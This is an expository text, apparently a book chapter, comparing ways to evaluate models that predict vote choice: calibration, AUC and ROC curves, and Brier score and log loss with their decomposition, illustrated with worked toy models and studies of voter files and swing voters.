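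The census doesn't record party registration, one of the best predictors of a vote, so Ghitza and Gelman's 2012 model used a national voter file. The file lists each person's party registration (in states that record it) and whether they voted in party primaries. Ghitza and Gelman matched survey respondents to the file, then applied the fitted model to everyone else on it. The model had 2,484 coefficients and covered almost 7 million combinations of characteristics, but they fitted it to only 17,424 respondents, who were older and richer than registered voters as a whole. The model gave each of the 191 million registered voters 100 slightly different probabilities of supporting Obama, reflecting uncertainty about the coefficients. Averaging over a group therefore gives 100 estimates of its support, and their spread shows how uncertain the estimate is.

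Ghitza and Gelman compared their model's estimates with exit polls. Both put Obama's support among African Americans at 94%. For Hispanic voters the model's estimate was 72% and the exit polls' was 70%, and for white voters the figures were 43% and 40%. The model also gave estimates where no exit poll existed. In Cuyahoga County, Ohio, estimated support for Obama ran from 45% in the richest income group to 88% in the poorest. The model didn't use the exit polls, but Ghitza and Gelman had shifted its probabilities in each county to match the official result. *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation* (2026) still treats this kind of correction as the state of the art. Exit polls also have errors, so the agreement shows that the estimates are plausible but can't show that they are right to within a point or two.

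Ghitza and Gelman contrast their aim with that of political campaigns, which were already scoring voter files with similar models. Campaigns mainly use the scores to rank people so that volunteers know whom to contact first. Survey analysts need estimates for groups, which a good ranking does not provide. Model D, the overconfident one, would rank voters as well as B for a campaign, but its estimate for either half of the voters would be off by 21 points.

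### Decisions that use the number itself

A campaign needs more than a ranking of voters when its rules use the probabilities themselves. Suppose it sends persuasion mail to voters with a 40% to 60% predicted chance of choosing R, on the theory that the rest have made up their minds. If the model underestimates R as in the "shifted up" row of the earlier table of shapes, these voters actually choose R between 50% and 69% of the time, so much of the mail goes to people who lean clearly toward R. The campaign also skips everyone with a prediction between 31% and 40%, though they actually choose R 40% to 50% of the time.

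Budget decisions also depend on the predicted probabilities. Suppose the campaign for R pays $50 for each extra person it gets to the polls. An extra voter with probability p of choosing R adds, on average, p votes for R and 1 − p for the opponent, a net gain of 2p − 1. Model D predicts 0.85 for the upper half of its voters, which gives a net gain of 0.70 and a price of about $71 per net vote. These voters actually choose R 64% of the time, so the net gain is 0.28 and the price is about $179. If television advertising wins votes at $100 each, the campaign should buy advertising, but Model D's predictions make turnout look cheaper. A campaign that has already decided to call the 10,000 most likely R voters regardless of the return doesn't need calibrated probabilities and can use Model D as it is.

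Good calibration guarantees that the people a rule selects match its description, but it doesn't limit how many people the rule selects. A rule that selects voters with predictions between 40% and 60% selects all 1,000 voters with model A, because A predicts 50% for everyone. With model B it selects nobody, because B's predictions are all 36% or 64%. With model C it selects 100 voters.

### The objection from model A

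The main objection to putting calibration first is that a model can be perfectly calibrated and still, like Model A, not distinguish any voter from any other. Card and Smith (2018), in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, favor calibration for estimating proportions, but they point out that predicting the base rate for every case is a trivial way to achieve it, so making calibration the only goal doesn't help. In practice, putting calibration first means using it to rule models out. Card and Smith fit a classifier in the ordinary way, which rewards informative predictions, and use calibration on held-out data only to choose between versions of it.

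A prediction of 0.50 is sometimes the best available. Gelman makes this point about elections in *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025), a reply to a complaint that forecasters had given up in 2024. He argues that a weather service that announces a 50% chance of rain hasn't given up either. This defense works when nobody has better information, but it doesn't justify A's predictions, because C's predictions for the same voters show that better information exists.

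The stronger reply is that calibration is a necessary condition, and that it becomes more demanding when we check it within groups. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) gives the formal version, calibration by group:

P(Y = 1 | prediction = p, group = a) = p, for every p and every group a.

Suppose model C's three sets of voters are registered Democrats (450 people), voters with no party (100) and registered Republicans (450). Of the registered Republicans, 96% vote for R. Model A predicts 0.50 for them, which is 46 points too low. Model B's highest prediction is 0.64, so its average for them is at least 32 points too low. Only C is calibrated within this group, and a pollster estimating R's share among registered Republicans needs that. The adding-up argument therefore doesn't support A for questions about a group.

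In the 2012 post, Gelman argues for an even broader version, in which a Bayesian's predictions should pass the test "conditional on any aspect of the data". In a comment below the post, he gives the example of checking Silver's forecasts for southern states alone. A model that passed for every group the data can define would have to use all the relevant information in the data. But nobody can check that many groups. Splitting 1,000 voters into 20 groups with five bins each leaves an average of ten people per bin, too few for a useful check.

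The result also depends heavily on which groups we check. Model A would pass if we checked it separately for people born on odd and even days of the month. It fails only in groups that vote differently from one another, such as registered Republicans and registered Democrats, and anyone who can find those groups can already build a model that separates R voters from D voters.

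## What AUC measures and the case for putting discrimination first

People who put discrimination first usually measure it by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

### The ROC curve

To turn predicted probabilities into predicted votes, we choose a threshold and label everyone at or above it R and everyone below it D. The hit rate is the share of R voters labeled R, and the false alarm rate is the share of D voters labeled R. Lowering the threshold raises the hit rate, but it also raises the false alarm rate.

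We can illustrate this with the thousand voters from the earlier worked example, of whom 490 chose R and 510 chose D. We know only which of five bins each voter is in, so we treat everyone in a bin as having the same prediction.

| Threshold | R voters at or above it | D voters at or above it | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 183 | 37 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 302 | 98 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
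| 0.4 | 377 | 173 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 445 | 305 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 490 | 510 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the hit rate (vertical axis) against the false alarm rate (horizontal axis) for every possible threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that no voter is above it, and ends at the top right, where every voter is. If some threshold separated the two sides perfectly, the curve would run straight up the left edge and then along the top. If the predictions had nothing to do with the votes, the same share of R voters as of D voters would be above any threshold, and the curve would follow the diagonal. The diagonal therefore marks the worst result short of ranking voters backwards, unlike on a calibration plot, where it marks perfect calibration.

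The area under the curve in this example is about 0.78. A perfect model has an area of 1, and a model with no discrimination has an area of 0.5.

### AUC as a probability over pairs

The area equals the chance, mentioned earlier, that a random R voter has a higher prediction than a random D voter, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = P(R voter's prediction is higher) + ½ × P(the two predictions are equal)

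To see why this equals the area, suppose the threshold is set at one D voter's prediction. The hit rate is then the share of R voters who rank above that D voter (apart from ties). Averaging this share over all D voters gives the curve's average height across the plot, which is the area under it.

The four models cover the same thousand voters, few enough to work out each AUC by hand. Pairing each of the 500 R voters with each of the 500 D voters gives 250,000 pairs.

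| Model | R voter higher | Tied | D voter higher | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 250,000 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 102,400 | 115,200 | 32,400 | 0.64 |
| C | 229,824 | 18,052 | 2,124 | 0.955 |
| D | 102,400 | 115,200 | 32,400 | 0.64 |

For model B, 320 R voters are in the upper group and 320 D voters are in the lower one, so the R voter has the higher prediction in 320 × 320 = 102,400 pairs. The order is wrong in 180 × 180 = 32,400 pairs, and the rest are ties. Counting each tie as half a correct pair gives 160,000 correct pairs, which is 64% of all pairs.

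Models A, B and C are all perfectly calibrated, but their AUCs range from no discrimination to nearly complete discrimination. We can therefore infer almost nothing about a model's AUC from its calibration, or about its calibration from its AUC. Model D's probabilities are 21 points off for every voter, but it has the same AUC as B because it ranks the voters in the same order, and AUC depends only on that order.

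Lenders use the same count to judge credit scores. *The Gini-Bayes Connection* (Burakov, 2026) works through an example with 95 borrowers who repaid and 20 who defaulted, which makes 1,900 pairs. The defaulter has the riskier rating in 1,192 pairs, the safer rating in 357, and the same rating in 351, so the AUC is 0.72. Lenders usually report the Gini coefficient, or accuracy ratio, which is the correct pairs minus the wrong ones as a share of all pairs. It is 0.44 here and always equals 2 × AUC − 1.

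There is no agreed standard for a good AUC. *Risk prediction for individual patients* (van Dalen, 2026) reports that medical researchers generally call values below 0.6 poor and values above 0.8 good, but may call values in between poor, moderate, fair or good, with no clear rationale.

### What determines the AUC of a calibrated model

If a model is calibrated, we can calculate its AUC from its predictions alone, without looking at any votes. Pick two voters at random, and call the higher prediction p and the lower one p′. The chance that the voter at p chose R and the voter at p′ chose D is p(1 − p′). In that case the predictions have the two in the right order. The chance of the opposite, which puts them in the wrong order, is p′(1 − p). Subtracting gives

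p(1 − p′) − p′(1 − p) = p − p′

So the chance of a correct order exceeds the chance of a wrong order by the gap between the two predictions. Averaged over all pairs of voters, this excess is E|P − P′|, where P and P′ are the predictions for two randomly chosen voters.

AUC counts only pairs in which one voter chose R and the other chose D. If the base rate is m, a random pair is like this with probability 2m(1 − m). Among these pairs, the share in the right order minus the share in the wrong order is therefore E|P − P′| / (2m(1 − m)). This is 2 × AUC − 1, and solving for AUC gives

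AUC = ½ + E|P − P′| / (4m(1 − m))

The same formula follows from results that Wüthrich (2022) proved in *Model Selection with Gini Indices under Auto-Calibration*, a paper about insurance pricing. Under this formula, the AUC of a calibrated model depends only on the base rate and how spread out the predictions are.

We can check the formula against the pair counts. With a base rate of 0.50, 4m(1 − m) is 1, so AUC is 0.5 plus the average gap between two random voters' predictions. In model B, the two voters are in different groups half the time, and their predictions differ by 0.28 when they are. The average gap is 0.14, so the AUC is 0.64. In model C, the two voters are in opposite end groups 40.5% of the time, with a gap of 0.92. Another 18% of the time, one is in the middle group and the other is in an end group, with a gap of 0.46. The average gap is 0.3726 + 0.0828 = 0.4554, so the AUC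 is 0.955. In model A, every gap is zero, so the AUC is 0.5.

Suppose instead that the predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average gap between two random points on that interval is 1/3, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. It isn't higher, even though the predictions cover the whole range, because many voters are near the middle, where votes are hard to predict. Van Dalen simulated perfectly calibrated risk scores with four different distributions. Evenly spread scores for 100,000 people also gave an AUC of 0.83. Scores bunched near 0 and 1 gave 0.93, scores in a bell curve around 0.5 gave 0.67, and a bell curve half as wide gave 0.58.

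Stern (2023), in *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models*, offers a shortcut that uses the standard deviation (SD) of the predictions instead of the average gap:

AUC ≈ ½ + 0.28 × SD / (m(1 − m))

It works for several common shapes, up to an AUC of about 0.75. If a calibrated model's predictions have a standard deviation of 0.10, its AUC is about 0.61 in an evenly divided state and about 0.68 in a state where R gets 20% of the vote. The second AUC is higher because votes vary less in that state, so the same spread in predictions is larger relative to the variation in votes. AUCs from electorates with different base rates are therefore not directly comparable.

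The formula also limits the AUC of calibrated models whose predictions cover a narrow range. The 1992 model that predicted support for Bush from income gave probabilities between 0.26 and 0.55. If a model with that range is calibrated, its AUC can't exceed about 0.65, even if every voter is in the lowest or highest income group. If voters' predicted probabilities were spread more evenly over the range, the AUC would be about 0.60.

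The formula gives the wrong AUC for a miscalibrated model. For model D the average gap is 0.35, so the formula gives 0.85, far above the actual AUC of 0.64. Tasche's *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (2025) calls an AUC calculated from the predictions in this way the "implied AUC". Burakov compares the implied and actual Gini coefficients to check calibration. If the implied figure is higher, the predictions are more spread out than the votes justify, so the model is overconfident. In the five-bin example, the implied AUC is 0.83 and the actual AUC is 0.78, which indicates overconfidence, as does the calibration slope of 0.77. This check can miss a model that is too favorable to one candidate throughout, so Burakov also requires the average prediction to match the base rate.

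### Calibration is easier to repair

The main argument for putting discrimination first is that a model's calibration can be corrected later but its discrimination can't. Platt scaling, for instance, turns model D into B by multiplying each logit by 0.33, and it needs only a sample of voters whose choices are known. No such formula can turn B into C, because any correction that uses only B's predictions must give all 500 voters at 0.64 the same new number, although 320 of them voted R and 180 voted D. Separating those voters requires more information about them, such as their party registration.

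*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) gives a general proposition that recalibration leaves AUC unchanged if it preserves the order of the predictions. The predictions affect AUC only through how they rank pairs of voters. If the correction never reverses or merges two different predictions, correctly ordered pairs stay correct, incorrectly ordered pairs stay incorrect, and ties stay tied.

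The proposition as Manokhin states it is slightly too broad, because it covers corrections with flat stretches, which give the same new probability to voters who had different ones. Isotonic regression, a popular method that fits a rising staircase to the data, produces such stretches. The resulting ties can change AUC in either direction. Merging the top two groups of model C, for example, gives a group with 482 R voters out of 550. Assigning all 550 voters a probability of 0.876 keeps the model calibrated but lowers its AUC from 0.955 to 0.914. If a model had two groups in the wrong order, merging them would raise AUC, because a tie lowers AUC less than a wrong ordering does. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that isotonic regression fills in the dents that wrong orderings leave in the ROC curve of the data it is fitted to. But it can't separate voters whom the model scored the same.

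Recalibration changes AUC little in practice. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tried five recalibration methods on 21 kinds of model predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The average change in AUC was less than one percentage point for every method, and four of the five lowered it slightly. Part of the loss probably occurs because holding back data for recalibration leaves less for fitting the model.

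Manokhin used the results from 30 of these tasks to rank the models on discrimination, measured by AUC, and on calibration, measured by the test statistic Spiegelhalter's Z. Ranks run from 1 (best) to 21 (worst), and the table gives average ranks for six of the models.

| Model | AUC rank | Calibration rank |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for everyone | 20.5 | 2.1 |
| Support vector machine | 16.7 | 3.9 |
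| Logistic regression | 15.3 | 7.9 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 12.2 | 9.7 |
| XGBoost | 9.1 | 16.7 |
| CatBoost | 4.4 | 7.9 |

The best-calibrated model was the one that gives everyone the base rate, which is model A. Logistic regression, the standard method for vote choice, was also fairly well calibrated but ranked in the bottom half on AUC. XGBoost, which like CatBoost adds up many small decision trees, ranked the patients, customers and other cases in these tasks better than logistic regression did, but its probabilities were significantly miscalibrated in 97% of the tests. Recalibration with a method called Venn–Abers cut XGBoost's average Z from 8.70 to 1.26, where anything below 1.96 is consistent with good calibration. Manokhin concludes that people should get good discrimination first and repair calibration afterwards.

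These results don't show that logistic regression is a bad choice for predicting votes. The tasks come from many fields, and ranks don't show how large the differences are, so a model in fifteenth place may be only slightly worse than one in fifth. Recalibration with Venn–Abers also made CatBoost's predictions, which were already well calibrated, about 2% worse on overall measures of error.

Weather forecasters have a similar view of AUC. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) describes ROC curves as showing the predictive ability forecasts would have after perfect recalibration. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) notes that better calibration alone does not raise a forecast's AUC, while better resolution generally does. Resolution is the extent to which outcomes differ between cases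 with different forecasts.

Wüthrich adds that choosing the model with the highest AUC can be a mistake if the candidates aren't calibrated. This is because AUC can't distinguish between B and D. But among calibrated models that use the same facts about voters, the model with the highest AUC is the one that assigns each voter the true share of R voters among people with those facts. Only a model with more facts can do better. So the order of work this view recommends is sound as long as the analyst actually recalibrates every candidate before comparing their AUCs.

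Researchers often don't report calibration. Van Dalen looked at 44 abstracts of studies testing two well-known scores for the risk of heart disease. AUC appeared in 96% of them, and only 22% gave any figures for calibration. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) attributes AUC's popularity to the fact that it is easy to compute and interpret, and stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the model's output. Researchers can therefore report AUC without first checking that the output is meaningful as a probability.

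### What AUC leaves out

An obvious objection to AUC is that it depends only on the order of the predictions, not their values. We could replace model C's predictions with 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, in the same order, and the AUC would still be 0.955. But averaging them would then give R 0.2% of the vote instead of 50%.

Defenders of AUC can answer that nobody should use a model's predictions before recalibrating them. This doesn't address the other objections, which apply to calibrated models too.

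AUC counts every pair of an R voter and a D voter equally, including pairs that nobody needs to compare. Suppose again that model C's three groups are registered Democrats, voters with no party and registered Republicans. About 75% of the 250,000 pairs match an R voter who is a registered Republican with a D voter who is a registered Democrat, and anyone with the voter file could rank those correctly. Only 1% of the pairs are between two voters with no party. C gives all of those voters 0.50, so a campaign can't use it to find which of them lean toward R, even though its AUC is 0.955.

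Now suppose a better model is calibrated and gives 50 of these 100 voters a probability of 0.20 and the other 50 a probability of 0.80. AUC rises from 0.50 to 0.80 within the group, but only from 0.955 to 0.958 for the whole electorate. A researcher comparing the two models by overall AUC would probably call the difference negligible, though separating these 100 voters is the only part of the prediction that the campaign needed.

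Van Dalen gives a medical example. A score that includes age may look excellent at predicting death within ten years among people aged 19 to 80, because old people are much more likely to die than young people. The same score may look poor among people aged 70 to 80. Calculating AUC separately within the group that matters avoids this problem. For the same reason, AUCs for two vote-choice models aren't comparable if one study includes strong partisans and the other excludes them. A low AUC among voters with no party may also reflect how unpredictable those voters are.

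A single AUC can also hide that different users need different models. Suppose model E gives 50 voters a probability of 0, another 50 a probability of 1 and the remaining 900 a probability of 0.50, and is perfectly calibrated. Its AUC is 0.595, lower than model B's. But a campaign that can visit only 50 people would find 50 R voters with model E and about 32 with model B, while a campaign that can visit 500 people would find 275 with E and 320 with B. The two models' ROC curves cross, and the full curves show where, but the areas under them don't.

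The statistician David Hand made a more technical version of this complaint in 2009. The best threshold depends on how much a campaign minds each of two mistakes. A campaign that minds a wasted visit to a D voter as much as a missed R voter should use a threshold of 0.50, and one that minds a missed R voter four times as much should use 0.20. Hand showed that AUC amounts to averaging the losses over many such trade-offs, with weights that depend on the model's own predictions. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2026) quotes his conclusion that AUC "evaluates different classifiers using different metrics." The weights shouldn't change with the model, because how much a campaign minds each mistake doesn't depend on which model it uses. Delong and Wüthrich prove a similar result for outcomes that can take any value, such as the cost of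 an insurance claim, and conclude that the Gini coefficient can be misleading for choosing between models.

AUC is still the chance that a random R voter ranks above a random D voter, and someone who wants to know that chance can use it. The complaint is that hardly anyone's decision depends on it.

For elections, the most serious objection is that AUC barely responds to a swing. Suppose the same thousand voters vote again, and R gains ten points in each of model B's groups, so that 46% of the lower group and 74% of the upper group now choose R. R wins 600 votes, but B's predictions still add up to 500, which would be a disastrous miss for a pollster. Yet B's AUC rises slightly, from 0.64 to 0.646. Tasche shows that AUC stays exactly the same if a swing changes the number of voters on each side but not the mix of predictions within each side.

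Once the result is known, an order-preserving correction can make the predicted totals match it, as Ghitza and Gelman did when they shifted their probabilities to match the official result in each county. Tasche points out that more than one correction will fit. New probabilities of 0.46 and 0.74 for B's two groups add up to 600 votes, and so do 0.40 and 0.80. AUC can help us choose between them. The first pair implies an AUC of 0.65 and the second an AUC of 0.71, so if we expect the model to discriminate about as well as it did before, at 0.64, we should choose the first. Tasche finds that keeping AUC constant is a sensible compromise between assuming too much about the new population and assuming too little. But this method needs the new vote total, which a pollster trying to forecast it doesn't have yet.

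## The case for scoring the probabilities as a whole

Models A and C do equally well on a calibration check, and models B and D have the same AUC. People who hold the third view score each predicted probability against the person's actual vote and average the scores. A model's average is worse if its probabilities are too extreme or if they don't separate people who vote differently, so this one number is enough to rank the models.

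### The Brier score and log loss

The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known score of this kind in 1950. For n voters with predictions p and votes y (1 for R, 0 for D), it is

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

A voter with a predicted probability of 0.70 of choosing R adds 0.30² = 0.09 to the sum if they choose R and 0.70² = 0.49 if they choose D. The best possible score is 0, and a model that gives everyone 0.50 always scores 0.25.

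The squaring gives the score its most useful property. Suppose a share q of some group votes for R and the model gives everyone in the group the probability p. The group's average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on p, so the model gets its best expected score by setting p equal to q. A score is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected result. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that any other probability gives a worse expected result.

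Scores that look equally sensible can fail this test. If we used the absolute difference between p and y, then for a group in which 64% vote for R, predicting 0.64 would average 0.46 and predicting 1 would average 0.36, so a modeler could improve the score by exaggerating. The misclassification rate, which is the share of voters who don't choose the candidate the model rated more likely, is proper but not strictly proper, as Dimitriadis and colleagues explain. It depends only on which side of 0.50 each prediction falls, so B and D both get 36%.

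Log loss is the other common strictly proper score. It is the average of −log(the probability the model gave to the voter's actual choice), using natural logarithms. A prediction of 0.70 for R has a log loss of 0.36 if the voter chooses R and 1.20 if the voter chooses D. The usual way to fit a logistic regression is to find the coefficients that minimize log loss on the fitting data.

The two scores differ most on extreme predictions. If a voter chooses R, giving R a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 results in almost the same Brier score (0.980 and 0.9998), but the log loss is 4.6 for the first and 9.2 for the second. If the prediction was exactly 0, the log loss is infinite, and so is the average over all voters. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared 17 sets of forecasts of strong solar flares on 431 days. The set with the best Brier score contained only zeros and ones, and its log loss was infinite.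 They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who rejected the idea that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously." For vote-choice models, a more practical concern is that some respondents misreport their votes, and a few such errors among people with predictions near 0 or 1 can dominate log loss.

### Splitting the score into parts

The expression (p − q)² + q(1 − q) already separates an error that the model could have avoided from one that it couldn't, given how it grouped the voters. The meteorologist Allan Murphy took this further in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), and his version is now standard. Let w be a group's share of all voters, p its predicted probability, q its observed frequency and m the base rate. Then

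Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

- miscalibration = Σ w(p − q)²
- resolution = Σ w(q − m)²
- uncertainty = m(1 − m)

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation that averages the expression over all groups to get Σ w(p − q)² + Σ wq(1 − q). The first sum is the miscalibration. The second is the variation in votes within the groups, which equals the total variation, m(1 − m), minus the variation between groups, Σ w(q − m)².

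Miscalibration is the average squared distance from the diagonal of the calibration plot. Resolution is the average squared distance between the observed frequencies and the base rate, so it is zero if every group votes alike. Uncertainty depends only on the election and equals the Brier score of a model that predicts the base rate for everyone.

The Brier skill score uses that model as the benchmark. It is 1 minus the model's Brier score divided by the benchmark's, so 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the base rate and a negative value is worse. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes the benchmark as a lazy forecaster to beat. Substituting the three parts gives

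Brier skill score = (resolution − miscalibration) / uncertainty

The table applies all this to the four models.

| Model | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Brier skill score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2500 | 0 | 0.693 |
| B | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.25 | 0.2304 | 0.078 | 0.653 |
| C | 0 | 0.1904 | 0.25 | 0.0596 | 0.762 | 0.220 |
| D | 0.0441 | 0.0196 | 0.25 | 0.2745 | −0.098 | 0.787 |

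Both scores rank the models C, B, A, D from best to worst. Model D ranks voters better than A does, with an AUC of 0.64 against 0.50, yet it scores worse than giving everyone 50%. D has the same resolution as B because it sorts the voters into the same two halves. But its predictions are 21 points off for every voter, which adds 0.21² = 0.0441 to its Brier score, more than twice what its resolution subtracts. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) states that a useful forecast needs more resolution than miscalibration.

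Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler way to get the same numbers. It replaces each prediction with the observed frequency of its group, which is perfect recalibration, and scores the result. Miscalibration is how much the score improves, and resolution is how much better the recalibrated model scores than the base rate. Recalibrating D gives B, so D's miscalibration is 0.2745 − 0.2304 = 0.0441 and its resolution is 0.2500 − 0.2304 = 0.0196. The same subtraction works for log loss, where D's miscalibration is 0.134 and its resolution is 0.040. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition to every proper score.

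Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in checking weather forecasts, note that recalibration can remove miscalibration but can't improve resolution. The Brier score adds the penalties for miscalibration and poor resolution in the same units.

### As sharp as possible, subject to calibration

Many statisticians describe this goal in the words of Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), who propose in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* maximizing the sharpness of the forecasts subject to calibration. Sharpness means how concentrated a forecast is, which for a vote means how close it is to 0 or 1. We can measure sharpness from the forecasts alone, but measuring calibration also requires the votes.

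Gneiting and colleagues were reacting to a simulation in which calibration checks failed to identify the best forecaster. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number from a bell curve centered on a different value. One forecaster knew the center and stated the right curve. Another ignored it and always stated the same wide curve, like a model that gives everyone the base rate. The other two made random errors. All four passed, or very nearly passed, the standard check for forecasts of this type. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that the check should be used with a measure of sharpness.

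For a calibrated vote-choice model, the predictions equal the observed frequencies, so resolution is the variance of the predictions. Its Brier score is therefore m(1 − m) minus that variance, and among calibrated models the one with the most spread-out predictions has the lowest Brier score. This is why C has a lower score than B, and B a lower score than A. Sharpness doesn't help without calibration, though. The variance of D's predictions is 0.1225, six times B's, but all of the extra spread is exaggeration.

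AUC also increases with spread, but it can rank calibrated models differently from the Brier score. Model E, which gives 100 voters a probability of 0 or 1 and the other 900 a probability of 0.50, has a lower AUC than B (0.595 against 0.64) but a better Brier score (0.225 against 0.230). AUC depends on the average gap between two voters' predictions, while the Brier score depends on squared distances, so a few certain predictions affect it more.

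### Three plots side by side

Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend three graphs, which they call a triptych: a calibration plot, a ROC curve and a Murphy diagram, which shows overall performance for every possible threshold.

Each point on a Murphy curve represents a campaign for R that visits everyone with a predicted probability above a threshold θ. The campaign can waste a visit on a D voter or miss an R voter. θ is the right threshold if the losses from these two mistakes are in the ratio θ to 1 − θ, or 1 to 4 at a threshold of 0.20. The height of the curve at θ is the average loss per person, counting 2θ for a wasted visit and 2(1 − θ) for a missed R voter, so lower is better. The area under the curve is the Brier score, which is therefore an average over all these campaigns, with each threshold counting equally.

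| Threshold | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.056 | 0.360 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.360 | 0.086 | 0.360 |
| 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.056 | 0.360 |

The curves show how D can rank voters better than A and still be worse overall. A campaign that uses a threshold of 0.50 makes 360 mistakes with D and 500 with A, so it should prefer D. A campaign that uses a threshold of 0.20 should visit everybody, because even the half of voters that D ranks lower choose R 36% of the time. With A it visits everybody and wastes 500 visits. With D it skips the lower half, because D's prediction for them is 0.15. It then wastes 180 visits and misses 180 R voters, each of whom counts as four wasted visits, for a total equivalent to 900 wasted visits. D loses to A overall because its exaggerated predictions do harm at more thresholds than its better ranking helps.

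C's Murphy curve is lower than the others at almost every threshold and never higher, so every campaign should choose C, and C scores better under every proper scoring rule. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that when one of two calibrated models is sharper than the other in a strict sense, its Murphy curve and its ROC curve are both superior. They also prove that the Murphy curves of two calibrated models cross as many times as their ROC curves do. The curves of B and E cross twice. B is better at thresholds between 0.40 and 0.60, and E is at least as good at all others.

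Their main example compares four sets of daily forecasts of moderate solar flares, which occurred on 30% of the 577 days. The last column of this table gives the Brier score without the miscalibration part.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score if recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA (United States) | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.138 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.158 |
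| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.177 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.159 |

The Korean forecasts have a better Brier score than the Dublin ones. But the Korean forecasts are already well calibrated, so recalibration can't improve them much. The Dublin forecasts are poorly calibrated, and correcting that would bring their score close to the Belgian one. The Dublin forecasts are therefore the better choice for anyone who can recalibrate them first, and the Korean ones for anyone who can't.

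Three plots get crowded when there are many models, so Dimitriadis and colleagues plot each model as one point, with miscalibration on the horizontal axis and resolution (which they call discrimination) on the vertical. Models on the same diagonal line have the same overall score. The researchers used this plot for a contest in which 160 teams predicted, among other things, which of 1,103 families had been evicted. The organizers' benchmark models clustered near the corner where both values are zero, meaning they were well calibrated but hardly distinguished one family from another.

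### A study of swing voters

Political scientists use these measures together. The fullest example is Hare and Kutsuris's *Measuring Swing Voters with a Supervised Machine Learning Ensemble* (2022). They predicted which Americans would be swing voters in the 2012 presidential election, so the outcome is 1 for a swing voter and 0 for anyone else.

The data came from a survey project that interviewed 43,998 people in December 2011, once during 2012 and again after the election. Hare and Kutsuris counted people as swing voters if they had voted for one party's candidate in 2008 and the other's in 2012, or if they had voted for the same party both times but said during the 2012 campaign that they were undecided or intended to switch. This gave 2,294 swing voters and 14,881 others. Of these, 12,914 had complete answers, and 13% of them were swing voters. Hare and Kutsuris fitted their models on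 8,395 of them, chosen at random, and held out the other 4,519.

All 45 predictors came from the first interview, before the campaign. They included age, race, income, party identification, political knowledge, views on issues such as taxes and immigration, and which issues the person considered important. Hare and Kutsuris expected swing voters to be people under conflicting pressures, such as a Democrat with conservative economic views. A model can identify such people only if it uses predictors in combination.

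They therefore built an ensemble, a weighted average of several models' predictions. They tuned eight methods for the highest AUC and had each predict outcomes for people it had not seen during fitting. They then used a regression to find the weights that best reproduced the actual outcomes, requiring that no weight be negative and that the weights add up to 1. Four methods got nearly all the weight: two that average or add up many decision trees (0.32 and 0.27), a regression with interactions between pairs of predictors (0.23) and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups (0.17). The baseline was a generalized additive model, which is like a logistic regression in which each predictor can have a curved effect. It adds the predictors' effects together, so it misses interactions between them.

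| Held-out result | Ensemble | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Brier skill score | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Share of swing voters it identified | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Share of other voters it identified | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Share of all labels correct | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The last row is the least informative, because predicting that nobody is a swing voter would be right 87% of the time. The ensemble and the baseline differ more in the third row. Of the nearly 600 swing voters in the held-out group, the ensemble found about 335 and the baseline about 130.

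The scores also had some predictive value for later elections. When Hare and Kutsuris used them to predict who would switch parties between 2012 and 2016, the AUC was 0.76 and the skill score was 0.10. Swing voting is much harder to predict than the vote itself. An ensemble built in the same way to predict support for Mitt Romney over Barack Obama had an AUC of 0.996 (Hare and Kutsuris 2022, *Online Appendix*).

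The ensemble was underconfident on the calibration plot. Its curve was S-shaped, a little below the diagonal for low predictions and above it for high ones. The baseline was well calibrated for low predictions but erratic for high ones. An S-shaped curve is typical of averaged models. *Probability calibration*, a guide to the Python library scikit-learn, explains why it occurs in a random forest. If a person's probability should be 0, trees can only err upward, so the average is too high unless every tree predicts 0. The reverse happens near 1. Support vector machines produce an even stronger S-shape, according to the guide.

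### Platt scaling

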